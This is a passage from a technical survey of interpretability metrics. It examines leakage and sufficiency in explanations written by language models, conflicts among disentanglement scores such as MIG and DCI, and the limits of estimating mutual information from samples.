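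Puli and colleagues address leakage by measuring it directly, as the mutual information between the label and the method's choice of inputs, given the values of those inputs. This quantity is zero exactly when nothing leaks. They use it to build a test, STRIPE-X, and prove that the test ranks every explanation without leakage above every explanation with it. An explanation that always shows the same useless input therefore outranks an informative one that leaks slightly. They also used STRIPE-X to detect leakage in explanations that a language model had written for the sentiment of film reviews.

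Small differences in concept scores can reveal the class. Suppose a bird classifier gives "hooked beak" a value of 0.81 for every hawk and 0.82 for every falcon. A person would read both values as "yes", but a trained map can use the second decimal to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The concept set would then seem more complete than the named concepts justify. Rounding every value to yes or no prevents this, though it may also discard real information about how strongly a concept is present.

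### Explanations in words

Free text leaves even more room for leakage, because a sentence can state the answer. Zhu and Rudzicz (2023), in *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, estimated how much information such explanations carry. Their data were pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They compared ChatGPT's explanations with words that people had highlighted. ChatGPT's prompt consisted of the two sentences, "The label is", the label and "because".

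ChatGPT therefore had the label before it wrote the explanation. An explanation that begins "This is a contradiction because…" reveals the label whatever reason follows, so I(Y;E) could be high even if the reasons were bad. The label also came from the dataset, so the score describes the data and not any model.

Zhu and Rudzicz turned each explanation into a list of numbers with one of three embedding models, then trained a predictor to recover the label from those numbers. They also had another language model rate the reasoning in the explanations for informativeness, causal support, convincingness and coherence. These ratings accounted for only 16% to 21% of the variation in I(Y;E). With one embedding model, clearer and more coherent texts by ChatGPT carried more information about the label, but with another they carried less, and with the third there was no relationship. Zhu and Rudzicz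 acknowledge that the ratings are a rough measure, but the results give no reason to treat I(Y;E) as a measure of good reasoning.

They also estimated how much information explanations share with the input, which they called relevance. They want relevance to be high, because an explanation unrelated to the input may be a hallucination. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez want the same quantity to be low, because it measures detail. Both views are reasonable, so we can't judge whether a value is good or bad without knowing what else the explanation contains.

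The same difficulty arises when a language model explains its own answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) notes that the explanation comes from a separate computation that starts after the answer has been given. That computation might not use the internal state behind the decision and might instead produce a plausible story from the answer. If an explanation omits a known cause, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model ignored that cause while writing or used it without naming it.

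*Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies explanations across languages, pairs sufficiency with comprehensiveness. Sufficiency is high if the model gives the same answer when it sees only the evidence that the explanation cites. Comprehensiveness is high if removing that evidence changes the answer. An explanation with high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness could justify the answer by itself, but the model could have used other cues to reach it. The paper treats this combination as typical of tidy summaries that don't reflect what the model relied on. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) scores language models' explanations on both tests and cautions that such scores don't recover the internal computation.

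Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, designed a sufficiency score for free text. Older tests often plant a hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it, so they can only catch failures that the tester thought of. The new score, SCSuff, works like this:

1. The language model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The same model sees the explanation and writes other inputs that could have the same explanation.
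3. The model answers those new inputs.
4. An information-theoretic measure compares the new answers with the original one. If they match, the explanation was sufficient.

The second step is needed because sufficiency depends on which inputs are possible. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if a model's output can vary among inputs with the same explanation, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. For example, "The review contains a complaint" may be enough to determine the output if reviewers complain only about films, but not if they also complain about the popcorn. SCSuff takes the possible inputs from the model itself, which should favor the model.

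Language models' explanations were generally insufficient, and larger and more accurate models did hardly any better. The scores agreed with the older targeted tests where both applied. The models' internal states at the last token predicted which explanations would score highest and lowest.

A low SCSuff score is therefore informative, since the explanation fails by the model's own standard. A high score is weaker evidence. For example, "the review is negative" counts as a sufficient explanation for the answer "negative" under this definition, because every input that fits it gets the same answer.

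### Baselines and length limits

One reply to leakage is to count only what an explanation adds to some baseline B:

I(E;Y|B) = H(Y|B) − H(Y|E,B)

With exact mutual information, the baseline B must leave out some information about the answer that the explanation could supply. If B is the answer, no uncertainty remains, and every explanation scores 0. The same happens if B is the input and the model is deterministic. Zhu and Rudzicz mention an earlier score, REV, that compares each explanation with a vacuous one. If the vacuous text reveals the answer, an explanation can add information only for a predictor that doesn't make full use of that text.

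Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) used a weak reader of this kind in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*. Seven language models explained their answers to 2,590 multiple-choice science questions, then rewrote the explanations to be 10% to 90% shorter. A small model, Qwen3 1.7B, read the question, the explanation and the options, and the sufficiency score was the probability it gave to the correct option. To limit leakage, Zahedzadeh and Bahrak masked option letters and any option text copied word for word, but a paraphrase of the answer would not be masked.

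With no explanation, the small model already gave the correct option an average probability of 81% in English and 73% in a Persian translation. A sufficiency score of 85% in English would therefore be a gain of only four points. (The Persian baseline is strangely high. The small model was right on only 48% of those questions, and when it picks a wrong option, the correct one can have a probability of at most half. The average should therefore be at most about 74%, and could get near that only if the model were almost certain whenever it was right.) Shorter explanations often remained sufficient, but extreme shortening reduced sufficiency. The target was again the correct answer, not the explaining model's own answer.

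Zahedzadeh and Bahrak base their approach on the information bottleneck, a principle that rewards information about the output and charges for information about the input:

maximize I(E;Y) − β I(X;E)

where X is the input and β sets the price. They consider the exact calculation intractable for large language models, so they use the length of the text in place of the second term.

A penalty on detail rules out the raw input and the full activations as explanations, but not a copy of the answer. For a deterministic model and an explanation computed from the input, I(E;Y) can't exceed I(X;E), so with β between 0 and 1 the objective is at most (1 − β) H(Y), which a copy of the answer attains. A limit on length has the same weakness, since an answer such as "no" is shorter than most explanations. Both need to be combined with some control on leakage, such as the masking.

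### Bounding the complexity of the explanation

A copy of the answer is short, but producing it requires running the whole model. This suggests limiting the complexity of the rule that turns an input into a prediction. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) takes this approach. It defines an explanation as a function g that approximates the model f, and measures the explanation's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity K(g), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g.

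Rao then tries to connect program length to mutual information. One theorem states that if K(g) is well below the information that the model's output carries about its input, the explanation must have some error on average. The proof relies on the step

I(X;g(X)) ≤ K(g) + a constant

which is false. Take the function that returns its input unchanged, applied to random strings of a million bits. Its program is a few bytes long, yet it passes on all million bits. If the model is this same function, the program explains it perfectly, with an error of 0, although the theorem requires a positive error. K(g) measures how long it takes to state a rule, while I(X;g(X)) measures how much of the input gets through it, and a short rule can let everything through. Rao's next theorem, which bounds the complexity of an explanation from below by the number of bits needed to transmit the model's outputs,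 fails on the same example.

Still, if g is much simpler than f, the two must differ on at least one input, since otherwise the short program for g would also compute f. But a difference on one input may matter very little. Adding a list of the exceptions to g would make it an exact copy of f. For a yes/no model with 1,000-bit inputs, each exception takes about 1,000 bits to list. If the model is a trillion bits more complex than the explanation, the list needs at least about a billion entries. There are roughly 10³⁰¹ possible inputs, so if all are equally likely, the theorem still allows an average error of practically zero.

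Rao also argues that random functions are unexplainable, which is partly true. A counting argument shows that, for nearly every yes/no function on n bits, any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of 2ⁿ outputs is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for explanations almost as long as the table, but that is false, because a program that stores 60% of the table and answers "no" everywhere else is wrong on only about 20% of inputs. The valid result is about functions with no patterns to find, and a trained model presumably has many.

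Rao concludes from these theorems that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. For models too complex for anyone to grasp, this follows if "negligible error" means no serious mistake on any input, but not if it means a low average error, which is the kind of error that a score in bits limits.

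## Do different scores agree about the same representation?

MIG, DCI and InfoMEC differed sharply on the four toy representations, but those representations were built to expose such differences. If trained networks rarely merge, mask or duplicate factors, the scores might still rank real representations in the same order.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) tested this on a large scale in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, which extends a 2019 study. The paper also contains a proof that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions, and it is the source of the earlier description of scores as a matrix reduced to one number. The researchers trained 14,400 variational autoencoders on eight image datasets, using six methods meant to encourage disentanglement, six settings per method and 50 random seeds. They released more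 than 10,000 of these models.

They evaluated every model with seven scores, including MIG and DCI disentanglement. SAP works like MIG but compares the two best codes by how accurately they predict a factor instead of how many bits they carry about it. Modularity uses mutual information to check whether each code depends on only one factor. The other three require control over the factors. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores hold one factor fixed while the others vary, then test whether a classifier can tell from the codes which factor was fixed. The interventional robustness score (IRS) checks whether a code stays the same when unrelated factors change.

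All the scores except Modularity and, to some extent, IRS ranked the models similarly on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, and on two of its three variants. The correlations between scores were mild on the other datasets.

Another of their experiments shows how this affects choosing a model. They picked the best training setup according to one score and compared it with a randomly chosen setup, using a new random seed for both. On the same score and dataset, the chosen setup did at least as well 81.9% of the time. This fell to 62.1% on a different score, and to 52.7% when the dataset was also different, which is hardly better than picking at random.

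Two models trained on Shapes3D, a dataset of pictures of a single object in a room, show how far apart the scores can be.

| Model | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained with FactorVAE | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Trained with DIP-VAE-I | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The first model scores twice as high as the second on MIG, but the second scores higher on DCI. Locatello and colleagues also varied one code at a time and looked at the images each model generated. The two models looked about equally disentangled, with the second arguably slightly better.

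### The property and the matrix

One likely reason for the conflict is that MIG measures compactness, not disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues confirmed that this distinction matters in trained models by applying each score's summary formula to every score's matrix. On the same matrix, MIG, SAP and DCI compactness always correlated strongly with one another, while MIG and SAP correlated less with DCI disentanglement.

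This did not show in the original comparison, where MIG seemed closer to DCI disentanglement than to SAP, although MIG and SAP both subtract the second-best code's score from the best code's. This happened because MIG and SAP fill their matrices differently. SAP fits a simple classifier to each code separately, which gave many unrelated pairs of codes and factors a noticeable score.

Changing only the matrix also changed how the models ranked, by an amount that depended on the dataset. For the Shapes3D model with the highest DCI disentanglement, the most entangled factors appeared to be object color and size when the matrix came from decision trees, but viewing angle and wall color when it came from mutual information. The MIG and SAP formulas were less sensitive to the choice of matrix than the DCI and Modularity formulas. Even so, Locatello and colleagues recommend the DCI formula, ideally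 computed with both matrices.

Disentanglement and compactness correlated only because most of these models either gave each factor its own code or mixed everything together, so most had both properties or neither. These were small autoencoders with ten codes, and we shouldn't expect the correlation to carry over to an SAE with thousands of features, where feature splitting can destroy compactness without harming disentanglement.

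Training can also merge factors. Yamada, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *FAVAE*, trained a model on paths that curve toward one of two goals. When the pressure to compress was strong, the goal and the direction and degree of the curve could end up in a single code, and MIG could then become large. They excluded such cases from their results. Mahon and colleagues found a milder example in a model trained on Shapes3D, where the same code was the most informative about both size and color.

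*A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same kind of conflict. It compared several models on Shapes3D, with three training runs each. A DIP-VAE-II model had the highest DCI score, 0.867, and the highest FactorVAE score, 0.996. A β-VAE had the highest MIG and SAP scores, but these were only 0.169 and 0.224. The best scores therefore suggest strong disentanglement on DCI and FactorVAE but very little on MIG and SAP.

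Agreement between scores would matter less if every score predicted something useful. Locatello and colleagues found that higher scores didn't reliably go with more efficient later learning, a commonly claimed benefit of disentangled representations. They trained classifiers to recover the factors from the codes, using either 100 or 10,000 examples, and measured efficiency as the first accuracy divided by the second. The main exception was Shapes3D, where higher MIG and DCI disentanglement scores went with higher ratios for one of the two kinds of classifier.

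Higher scores went with higher accuracy on some datasets, but this may be because the scores partly measure how much information the codes contain. Locatello and colleagues also caution that few of their models were well disentangled, and that recovering the factors doesn't depend much on how the codes are arranged. They cite other work that found disentanglement had benefits for fairness and abstract visual reasoning.

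### Counterexamples

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) examines the scores' formulas to check whether each score is high for every representation that has the property it is meant to measure, and low for every representation that lacks it. DCI disentanglement, BetaVAE and FactorVAE are meant to measure whether each code responds to one factor, while MIG and SAP are meant to measure compactness.

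DCI disentanglement fails both tests. Suppose there are 11 factors and 11 codes, and each code has 80% of its importance on its own factor and 2% on each of the other ten. Sepliarskaia and colleagues consider this a good representation, but its DCI score is only 0.6 because the entropy formula penalizes spreading the remaining 20% over many factors. If that 20% fell on a single other factor, the score would be 0.79, even though a code with one strong secondary factor is arguably harder to interpret than a code with ten weak ones. InfoM uses only the largest share, so it would be 0.78 in both cases.

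The other counterexample has two factors and two codes. The first code has an importance of 1 for the first factor and 0 for the second, and the second code has 0.01 and 0.09. The second code's own score is 0.53, but it holds only one eleventh of the total importance, so the overall score is 0.957. The second code is arguably still mostly about one factor, but the larger problem is that the representation barely contains the second factor, and the overall score does not reflect this.

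The other scores in this group do no better. The FactorVAE score is a perfect 1 for three codes that each mix all three factors in nearly equal proportions. SAP, from the compactness group, relies on linear prediction. It therefore gives only 0.32 to a representation whose codes are the fifteenth powers of the factors, even though each code determines its factor exactly.

According to Sepliarskaia and colleagues, MIG is the only existing score that passes both tests. If one code captures a factor and the others carry no information about it, the gap is close to 1. A large gap means that one code is far more informative about the factor than any other. They state that this result concerns only compactness, and that a representation with a single code for everything would count as compact.

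They also give a family of representations in which the scores can diverge almost without limit. Two factors, each with 1 bit of entropy, have one dedicated code each, and a third code carries information about both. If a dedicated code has a bits about its factor and the shared code has b bits about each factor, then

MIG = |a − b| and DCI disentanglement = a / (a + b)

Some example values show how the two scores can move in opposite directions:

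| Bits in each dedicated code (a) | Bits per factor in the shared code (b) | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The first two rows have the same MIG, although the factors are almost separate in one and almost completely merged in the other. The third row has a high DCI score even though its codes contain hardly any information. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores would be perfect in every row.

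Sepliarskaia and colleagues propose their own score, 3CharM, which finds the best dedicated code for each factor and measures how much more that code reveals about its factor than about any other factor. Among the toy representations, the separate and duplicated ones score 1, the masked one scores 0.5 and the merged one scores 0. 3CharM therefore detects merging, which MIG misses, and doesn't penalize duplication.

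### Tests with known answers

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) judge MIG much more harshly. They sampled factors from a known distribution, usually with five factors and 1,000 samples, and computed the codes from them by a fixed rule instead of training an encoder. Any wrong result must therefore come from the score itself, not from failed training.

They also tested scores not discussed so far. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each factor with a different code so that the correlations are as strong as possible, then averages their absolute values. In their review of 62 papers on recovering hidden factors, 25 used MCC, more than any other score. R², the share of a factor's variance that a predictor can explain from all the codes, came next with nine papers. Two papers used DCI, and none used MIG. T-MEX is a newer score based on tests of conditional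 independence.

Joshi and colleagues require four things of a score:

1. It should depend on the codes and not on how strongly the factors correlate with one another.
2. It should be 1 if the codes capture everything that varies independently, and lower if they miss any of it.
3. It should not change just because there are more codes than factors.
4. It should be about 0 for codes that are pure noise.

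| Score | Correlated factors | Dropped factors | Extra codes | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCC | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| R² | passes | partly passes | fails | passes |
| DCI disentanglement | partly passes | partly passes | fails | partly passes |
| MIG | fails | fails | fails | partly passes |
| T-MEX | partly passes | fails | fails | partly passes |

No score passes all four. The paper isn't fully consistent about R², which its opening figure describes as robust to extra codes.

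**Correlated factors.** With one perfect code per factor, MIG fell from about 0.8 when the factors were independent to about 0.2 when their correlation was 0.99. The codes were equally good in both cases. (Even the 0.8 is below the ideal value of 1.)

MCC errs in the other direction. Suppose one code is the first factor plus half of the second, and the other code is the second factor plus half of the first. By the formula that Joshi and colleagues derive, MCC is 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. MCC rises because a mixture of two strongly correlated factors correlates almost perfectly with either one. DCI disentanglement stayed low for mixtures, but dropped to nearly 0 even at moderate mixing, so it didn't separate recoverable mixtures from useless representations.

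**Dropped factors.** Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable factors: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance follows from temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so a representation that stores only temperature and current loses no information. Ideally, a score would penalize omissions only when they lose information.

MCC can't do this, because it scores only the factors it matches. A representation that keeps one factor out of ten gets a perfect 1. MIG averages over all the factors with equal weight, so losing a factor lowers it, even if that factor was redundant. R² and DCI disentanglement detected a redundant factor when it followed from one other factor, as resistance does here, but not when it depended on two, as voltage does. That failure may come from the predictor, since a flexible enough one with sufficient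 data could learn to multiply current by resistance.

The paper gives contradictory accounts of how losing a non-redundant factor affects DCI disentanglement. According to the caption of its first figure, the score stays perfect even when nine of ten factors are lost, and a proof in the appendix supports this. A lost factor, like color in the masked representation, has no importance in the matrix, so it can't lower the average. But according to the caption of a later figure, the score declines steadily as factors are lost.

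Both can be right if the importances are scaled differently. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which applies DCI to language-model features, scales the importances for each factor to add up to 1. A predictor for a lost factor can only fit noise, but its importances still add up to 1. If these are spread evenly over the codes, disentanglement is 0.86 with nine of ten factors kept, 0.35 with five and 0 with one. A representation that keeps a single factor could therefore score 1 or 0 depending on a scaling step that papers seldom mention. Joshi and colleagues don't give this explanation, but it would fit their results.

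Scores can also disagree because they are averaged differently. *LatentVerse* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating representations, follows the standard practice of weighting DCI's disentanglement and compactness by importance while giving every factor equal weight in informativeness and MIG. With raw importances, losing a factor would lower informativeness and MIG but leave disentanglement and compactness unchanged.

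**Extra codes.** When several codes encode the same factor, MCC can pair the factor with only one of them. MCC was about 0.85 with two codes per factor (the sine and cosine of its value) and about 0.65 with ten, although the full set of codes always determined the factor exactly. MIG also fell. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1, which is correct because each code depended on only one factor.

DCI gave misleadingly high scores when every code was a mixture of all the factors, rising from about 0.42 with 1.5 codes per factor to about 0.80 with ten. With more mixtures to choose from, the predictor can probably rely on the few that lie close to a single factor. The same problem could inflate DCI scores for SAEs, which usually have far more features than there are labeled factors.

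**Noise.** Joshi and colleagues also computed null baselines, using random codes unrelated to the factors. When the number of codes equaled the number of factors and was half the number of samples, these random codes scored 0.83 on MCC. R² stayed close to 0. DCI disentanglement, MIG and InfoMEC were moderately inflated when samples were scarce.

The 0.83 looks too high for the experiment as described. The paper's calculation implies ten codes and 20 samples. With 20 samples, correlations between unrelated variables are around 0.2 in size, and the largest of ten would average about 0.42. Four samples would give roughly 0.83. A held-out fifth of the data would contain four samples, but the paper mentions such a split only for scores that need a trained predictor.

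The warning still holds, because 0.42 would be a poor score even for noise. But the ratio of codes to samples, which Joshi and colleagues use as their warning sign, can be misleading. Their formula for the noise level is approximately √(2 ln m / n), for m codes and n samples, so the number of samples matters much more than the number of codes. A language model with 4,096 activations per layer, tested on 400 samples, has a ratio of about 10, a hundred times their threshold, but the formula gives a noise level of only about 0.2. They recommend computing the score on random codes with the same numbers of codes, factors and samples, and reporting it next to the real score, which avoids this problem.

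### Why MIG passes one set of tests and fails the other

The proof by Sepliarskaia and colleagues assumes that when one code captures a factor, the other codes carry almost no information about it, which is reasonable if the factors are independent. Suppose that shape and color match in 90% of the pictures, so that most squares are blue and most circles are yellow, with each shape and each color equally common. In the separate representation, the color code now carries 0.53 bits about shape. The gap for shape is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47, and the gap for color is the same, so MIG is only 0.47 even though the representation has one perfect code per factor.

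*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) makes the same point with fruit. A code for shape that indicates a banana also reveals that the fruit is probably yellow. The paper proposes testing whether the other codes add any information about a factor once its own code is known. In the example above, the other codes add none, so the separate representation passes this test.

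In practice, they use two averages. The first averages, over factors, the share of each factor's entropy that its best code captures. This is MIG without the subtraction, which is the average that Chen and colleagues rejected. The second averages, over codes, the share of each code's information that concerns its main factor. For the rotated codes S + C and S − C, the second average is only ⅓, which shows that the codes mix factors. Neither average penalizes duplicate codes.

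Almudévar and Ortega found that when factors were dependent, the first average predicted accuracy on a later task more consistently than other scores. But the task was to recover a factor from a single code, which is nearly what that average measures.

The two papers also use different criteria for extra codes. A compactness score should fall when a factor is spread over several codes, whereas Joshi and colleagues want the score to stay the same if the codes together still identify the factor. No score can do both, so MIG fails this test partly because it was designed to measure compactness.

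The proof can fail even when the factors are independent. As we saw earlier, adding S xor C to the separate representation as a third code leaves MIG at 1, but changing the shape then changes two codes, which violates the definition of compactness that Sepliarskaia and colleagues use. Their conclusion about MIG therefore holds when the factors are independent and no information is hidden in combinations of codes. Neither condition is safe to assume for text, where properties such as topic and sentiment are often related.

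### When disagreement is acceptable

Scores that measure different properties don't have to agree. Eastwood and Williams separated their three scores for this reason, and *Structural Equation-VAE* (2025) describes the four measures it reports as "complementary". On this view, the scores of the Shapes3D models with MIGs of 0.66 and 0.33 don't contradict each other, because one model may be more compact and the other more disentangled.

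This defense is sound, but it doesn't cover disagreements about how to measure a single property. MIG and SAP are both meant to measure compactness, but they rank models differently when they use different matrices. DCI disentanglement can rank models differently when only the matrix changes, and its score can perhaps even go from 1 to 0 when only the scaling changes.

If the scores measure different things, as this defense holds, no single score can support a general claim that a representation is "disentangled" or "complete". Someone promoting either of the two Shapes3D models could truthfully report the score on which it does better. A usable claim has to name the property and the matrix, and state whether the factors are independent and what random codes would have scored.

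*Structural Equation-VAE* swaps DCI's definitions of disentanglement and completeness. It defines disentanglement as the concentration of each factor in a single code, and completeness as the degree to which each code is specific to one factor. A reader who relied on these definitions would take a high completeness score as evidence that each code has one meaning, when even the merged representation gets a perfect completeness score of 1.

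## How much does the number depend on how it is estimated?

We know the exact probabilities for the toy representations, but for a real network researchers have only a sample of inputs. They therefore need an estimator, a procedure that approximates the mutual information from that sample. Different estimators can give quite different values for the same representation.

### Counting points in bins

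Most published code for these scores uses a histogram, as Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Measuring Disentanglement*, a review of metrics. The program sorts each code's values into bins, does the same for the factor, and counts how many points fall into each pair of bins. It then treats the proportions as if they were the true probabilities:

Î(z;v) = Σ p̂(i,j) log₂ [p̂(i,j) / (p̂(i) p̂(j))]

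Here p̂(i,j) is the share of points whose code falls in bin i and whose factor falls in bin j. A common setting for MIG is 20 bins and 10,000 points.

This estimate is too high when the code and the factor are unrelated. The true value is then 0, and the estimate can't be negative. It equals 0 only if every pair of bins holds exactly the share of points that independence predicts, which almost never happens in a random sample.

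The average size of the error follows from a standard statistical test. For unrelated variables, 2N times the estimate, with natural logarithms, follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with an average of (Bx − 1)(By − 1), where N is the number of points and Bx and By are the numbers of bins. Therefore

average estimate ≈ (Bx − 1)(By − 1) / (2N) nats

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and it equals 1.44 bits. With 20 by 20 bins and 10,000 points, the formula gives 0.026 bits, which is negligible for a factor with 20 equally common values and an entropy of 4.32 bits. With 1,000 points it gives 0.26 bits. (The formula is somewhat too low when most pairs of bins hold only a few points.)

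MIG cancels part of this error. Suppose we have 1,000 points and ten codes that are unrelated to the factor. Each code seems to carry about 0.26 bits, but MIG subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, which leaves only about 0.01 bits.

The cancellation fails when one code captures the factor. If that code determines the factor exactly, only 20 of the 400 pairs of bins contain points, and its estimate isn't inflated, but the second-best code's estimate still is. With one perfect code and one unrelated code, the formula gives a MIG of about 0.94 instead of 1. This may explain part of why perfect codes for independent factors scored only about 0.8 with 1,000 samples in the tests by Joshi and colleagues.

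A completeness score such as I(E;Y)/H(Y) has no second term to subtract, so none of the error cancels. If an explanation method picked one of 1,000 phrases at random for each of 10,000 inputs to a balanced yes/no model, the score would be about 0.07 even though the phrases explain nothing.

Free text is the extreme case. If no two inputs get the same text, each explanation occurs once in the sample, together with one output. The histogram estimate of the remaining uncertainty about the output is then zero, so the score is a perfect 1 regardless of the texts' content. This is why Zhu and Rudzicz had to turn their texts into numbers and train a predictor.

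A simple check is to shuffle the explanations among the inputs and compute the score again. Any information that remains is due to chance, just as with random codes. Subtracting the shuffled score corrects the original only approximately, because this chance error is smaller when the variables are strongly related.

### Choosing the bins

Using fewer bins reduces this error but discards detail. With a single bin, the estimate is always 0. Carbonneau and colleagues know of no procedure for finding the right balance.

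The position of the bins matters too. In one of their experiments, each code was a strictly increasing function of its factor, so every code determined its factor exactly. They then curved the function more and more, until most of the codes' values lay close to the middle of the range. For the most curved version, their formula implies that the middle two of ten equally wide bins contain 97% of the points. The binned code then carries only about 1.1 of the binned factor's 3.3 bits. The scores based on mutual information fell below their maximum, even though the representation was still perfect. Bins with equal numbers of points would solve this particular problem.

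Carbonneau and colleagues also tested how many points each score needs. They generated random representations, computed the scores from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 points, and compared the results with those from 100,000 points. For nearly all the scores, 1,000 points were enough for a fair estimate. This fits the error formula, which gives only 0.06 bits for 1,000 points and ten by ten bins. But the test compares each score only with its own value at 100,000 points, so it can't detect an error that remains there, such as the one caused by badly placed bins.

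Researchers mostly want to compare models, though, and a comparison may still be right even if every score is off. Do and Tran (2019) offer some evidence for this in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*. They varied the number of bins for two scores on dSprites, the dataset of simple shapes. The first, RMIG, is a version of MIG that also works when nobody knows exactly how the factors produced the data. It rose as they added bins and levelled off above 200. The second, JEMMIG, also accounts for the joint entropy of each factor and its best code. It never levelled off, because finer bins always add entropy. Yet the order of the models stayed the same on both scores.

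This supports ranking models with a fixed number of bins. But the models in their study differed a lot. With 100 bins, the normalized RMIG for an object's horizontal position was 0.72 for a FactorVAE model and 0.41 for a β-VAE. A ranking based on gaps of 0.02 would change much more easily. A stable ranking also doesn't support an absolute claim, such as that an explanation captures 99% of a model's behavior.

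Do and Tran had more trouble when they estimated the information in many codes at once. For models with 15 or 20 codes, some estimates of how much information one code adds to the others were negative, although the true quantity can't be. RMIG and JEMMIG avoid this problem because they use one code at a time.

### Nearest neighbors and neural networks

Hsu and colleagues computed InfoM and InfoC for three models using different binning strategies and reported a "drastic effect" on the scores. For continuous codes, they therefore use a nearest-neighbor estimator, which needs no bins.

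Suppose pictures show four equally common shapes, one of which is a square. For each picture of a square, the estimator finds the three other squares with the closest values of a code, then counts all the pictures, of any shape, within that distance. It will count about 12 if the code is unrelated to shape, but only the three squares if the code separates squares from everything else. The ratio of 12 to 3 corresponds to log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is the full entropy of the four shapes. The estimator averages such logarithms over all the pictures, with small corrections.

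The user still has to choose the number of neighbors, but InfoM and InfoC hardly changed when Hsu and colleagues varied it. This stability doesn't show that the estimate is accurate. McAllester and Stratos (2020) note in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that earlier research found a classic nearest-neighbor method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information. This is manageable for a single code and a factor with only a few bits of information, but it becomes a serious problem for long vectors and texts.

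For such data, many researchers use neural networks. The best-known method, MINE, trains a network f to give high values to real pairs (x, y) and low values to pairs that someone has shuffled. It relies on the inequality

I(X;Y) ≥ average of f over real pairs − ln (average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

and adjusts f to make the right-hand side as large as possible. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, replace bins with MINE in their own score, partly because earlier work had shown that it converges to the true value.

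Convergence with unlimited data doesn't establish how much data is enough. The original paper on MINE included a proof that a moderate number of samples suffices, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof. The difficulty is that a very rare shuffled pair with a huge value of f can dominate the average of e^f, and a sample probably won't contain it.

The comparison of estimators used pairs of 128-dimensional vectors whose true mutual information could be calculated. Each estimator trained for 3,000 steps with 128 samples per step. The values are in nats.

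| True value | MINE | CPC | Difference of entropies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.13 | 2.57 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 9.38 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 34.56 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

Estimates from CPC, another neural method, can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of samples in a step, which is 4.85 for 128 samples. The last column shows McAllester and Stratos's own proposal, which trains one model to predict X without Y and another to predict X from Y, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's.

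The proposal did far better here, but under favorable conditions. McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator to come as close as possible to the true value, which nobody knows in practice. Their models also assumed a correct or nearly correct shape for the data. In general, each loss overestimates an entropy by an unknown amount, so the difference between two losses can be above or below the true value.

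These problems should matter less for Julka and colleagues' score, because it measures information about one factor at a time, and that information can't exceed the factor's entropy.

### Large values can't be guaranteed

McAllester and Stratos also prove that no estimator can avoid the problem entirely. Suppose a procedure takes N samples of two variables and returns a number that, with at least 99% probability, is no higher than their true mutual information. Suppose also that this guarantee holds for every possible distribution, so that the user needn't assume anything about the data. Then for any distribution and any N of at least 50, the returned number is, with at least 96% probability, no higher than

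2 ln N + 5 nats

For 10,000 samples, this limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. A million samples raise it only to about 47 bits. Even if the true mutual information is thousands of bits, a cautious procedure would still give an estimate no higher than this limit.

The proof builds an impostor distribution that looks the same in a sample but contains little information:

1. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. Any guaranteed lower limit on I(X;Y) is therefore also a guaranteed lower limit on H(X).
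2. Suppose X has so many possible values that most of them are very rare. Keep the common values as they are, but replace all the rare ones with about 34N² values that are equally likely.
3. With 10,000 samples, that makes 3.4 billion rare values. By the same calculation as in the birthday problem, even if every sample were one of them, there would be only about a 1.5% chance of drawing any value twice. In the original distribution, repeats among the rare values are just as unlikely.
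4. The two distributions therefore produce samples with the same pattern of repeats, and this pattern is all the procedure has to go on. The impostor's entropy is at most about 33 bits. The guarantee has to hold for the impostor too, so the procedure can't return a higher number for either one.

The argument applies only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. An assumption about the data can allow a stronger guarantee, but that guarantee is only as reliable as the assumption.

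This limit matters for long texts and for vectors of activations. When McAllester and Stratos applied their own estimator to pairs of related news articles, it gave about 120 bits of shared information. Guaranteeing 120 bits without assumptions would take at least about 10¹⁷ pairs, but they trained on 68,348. The information in an SAE's features can also exceed the limit. If 50 of 4,096 features are active at a time, the choice of which 50 can carry up to about 385 bits.

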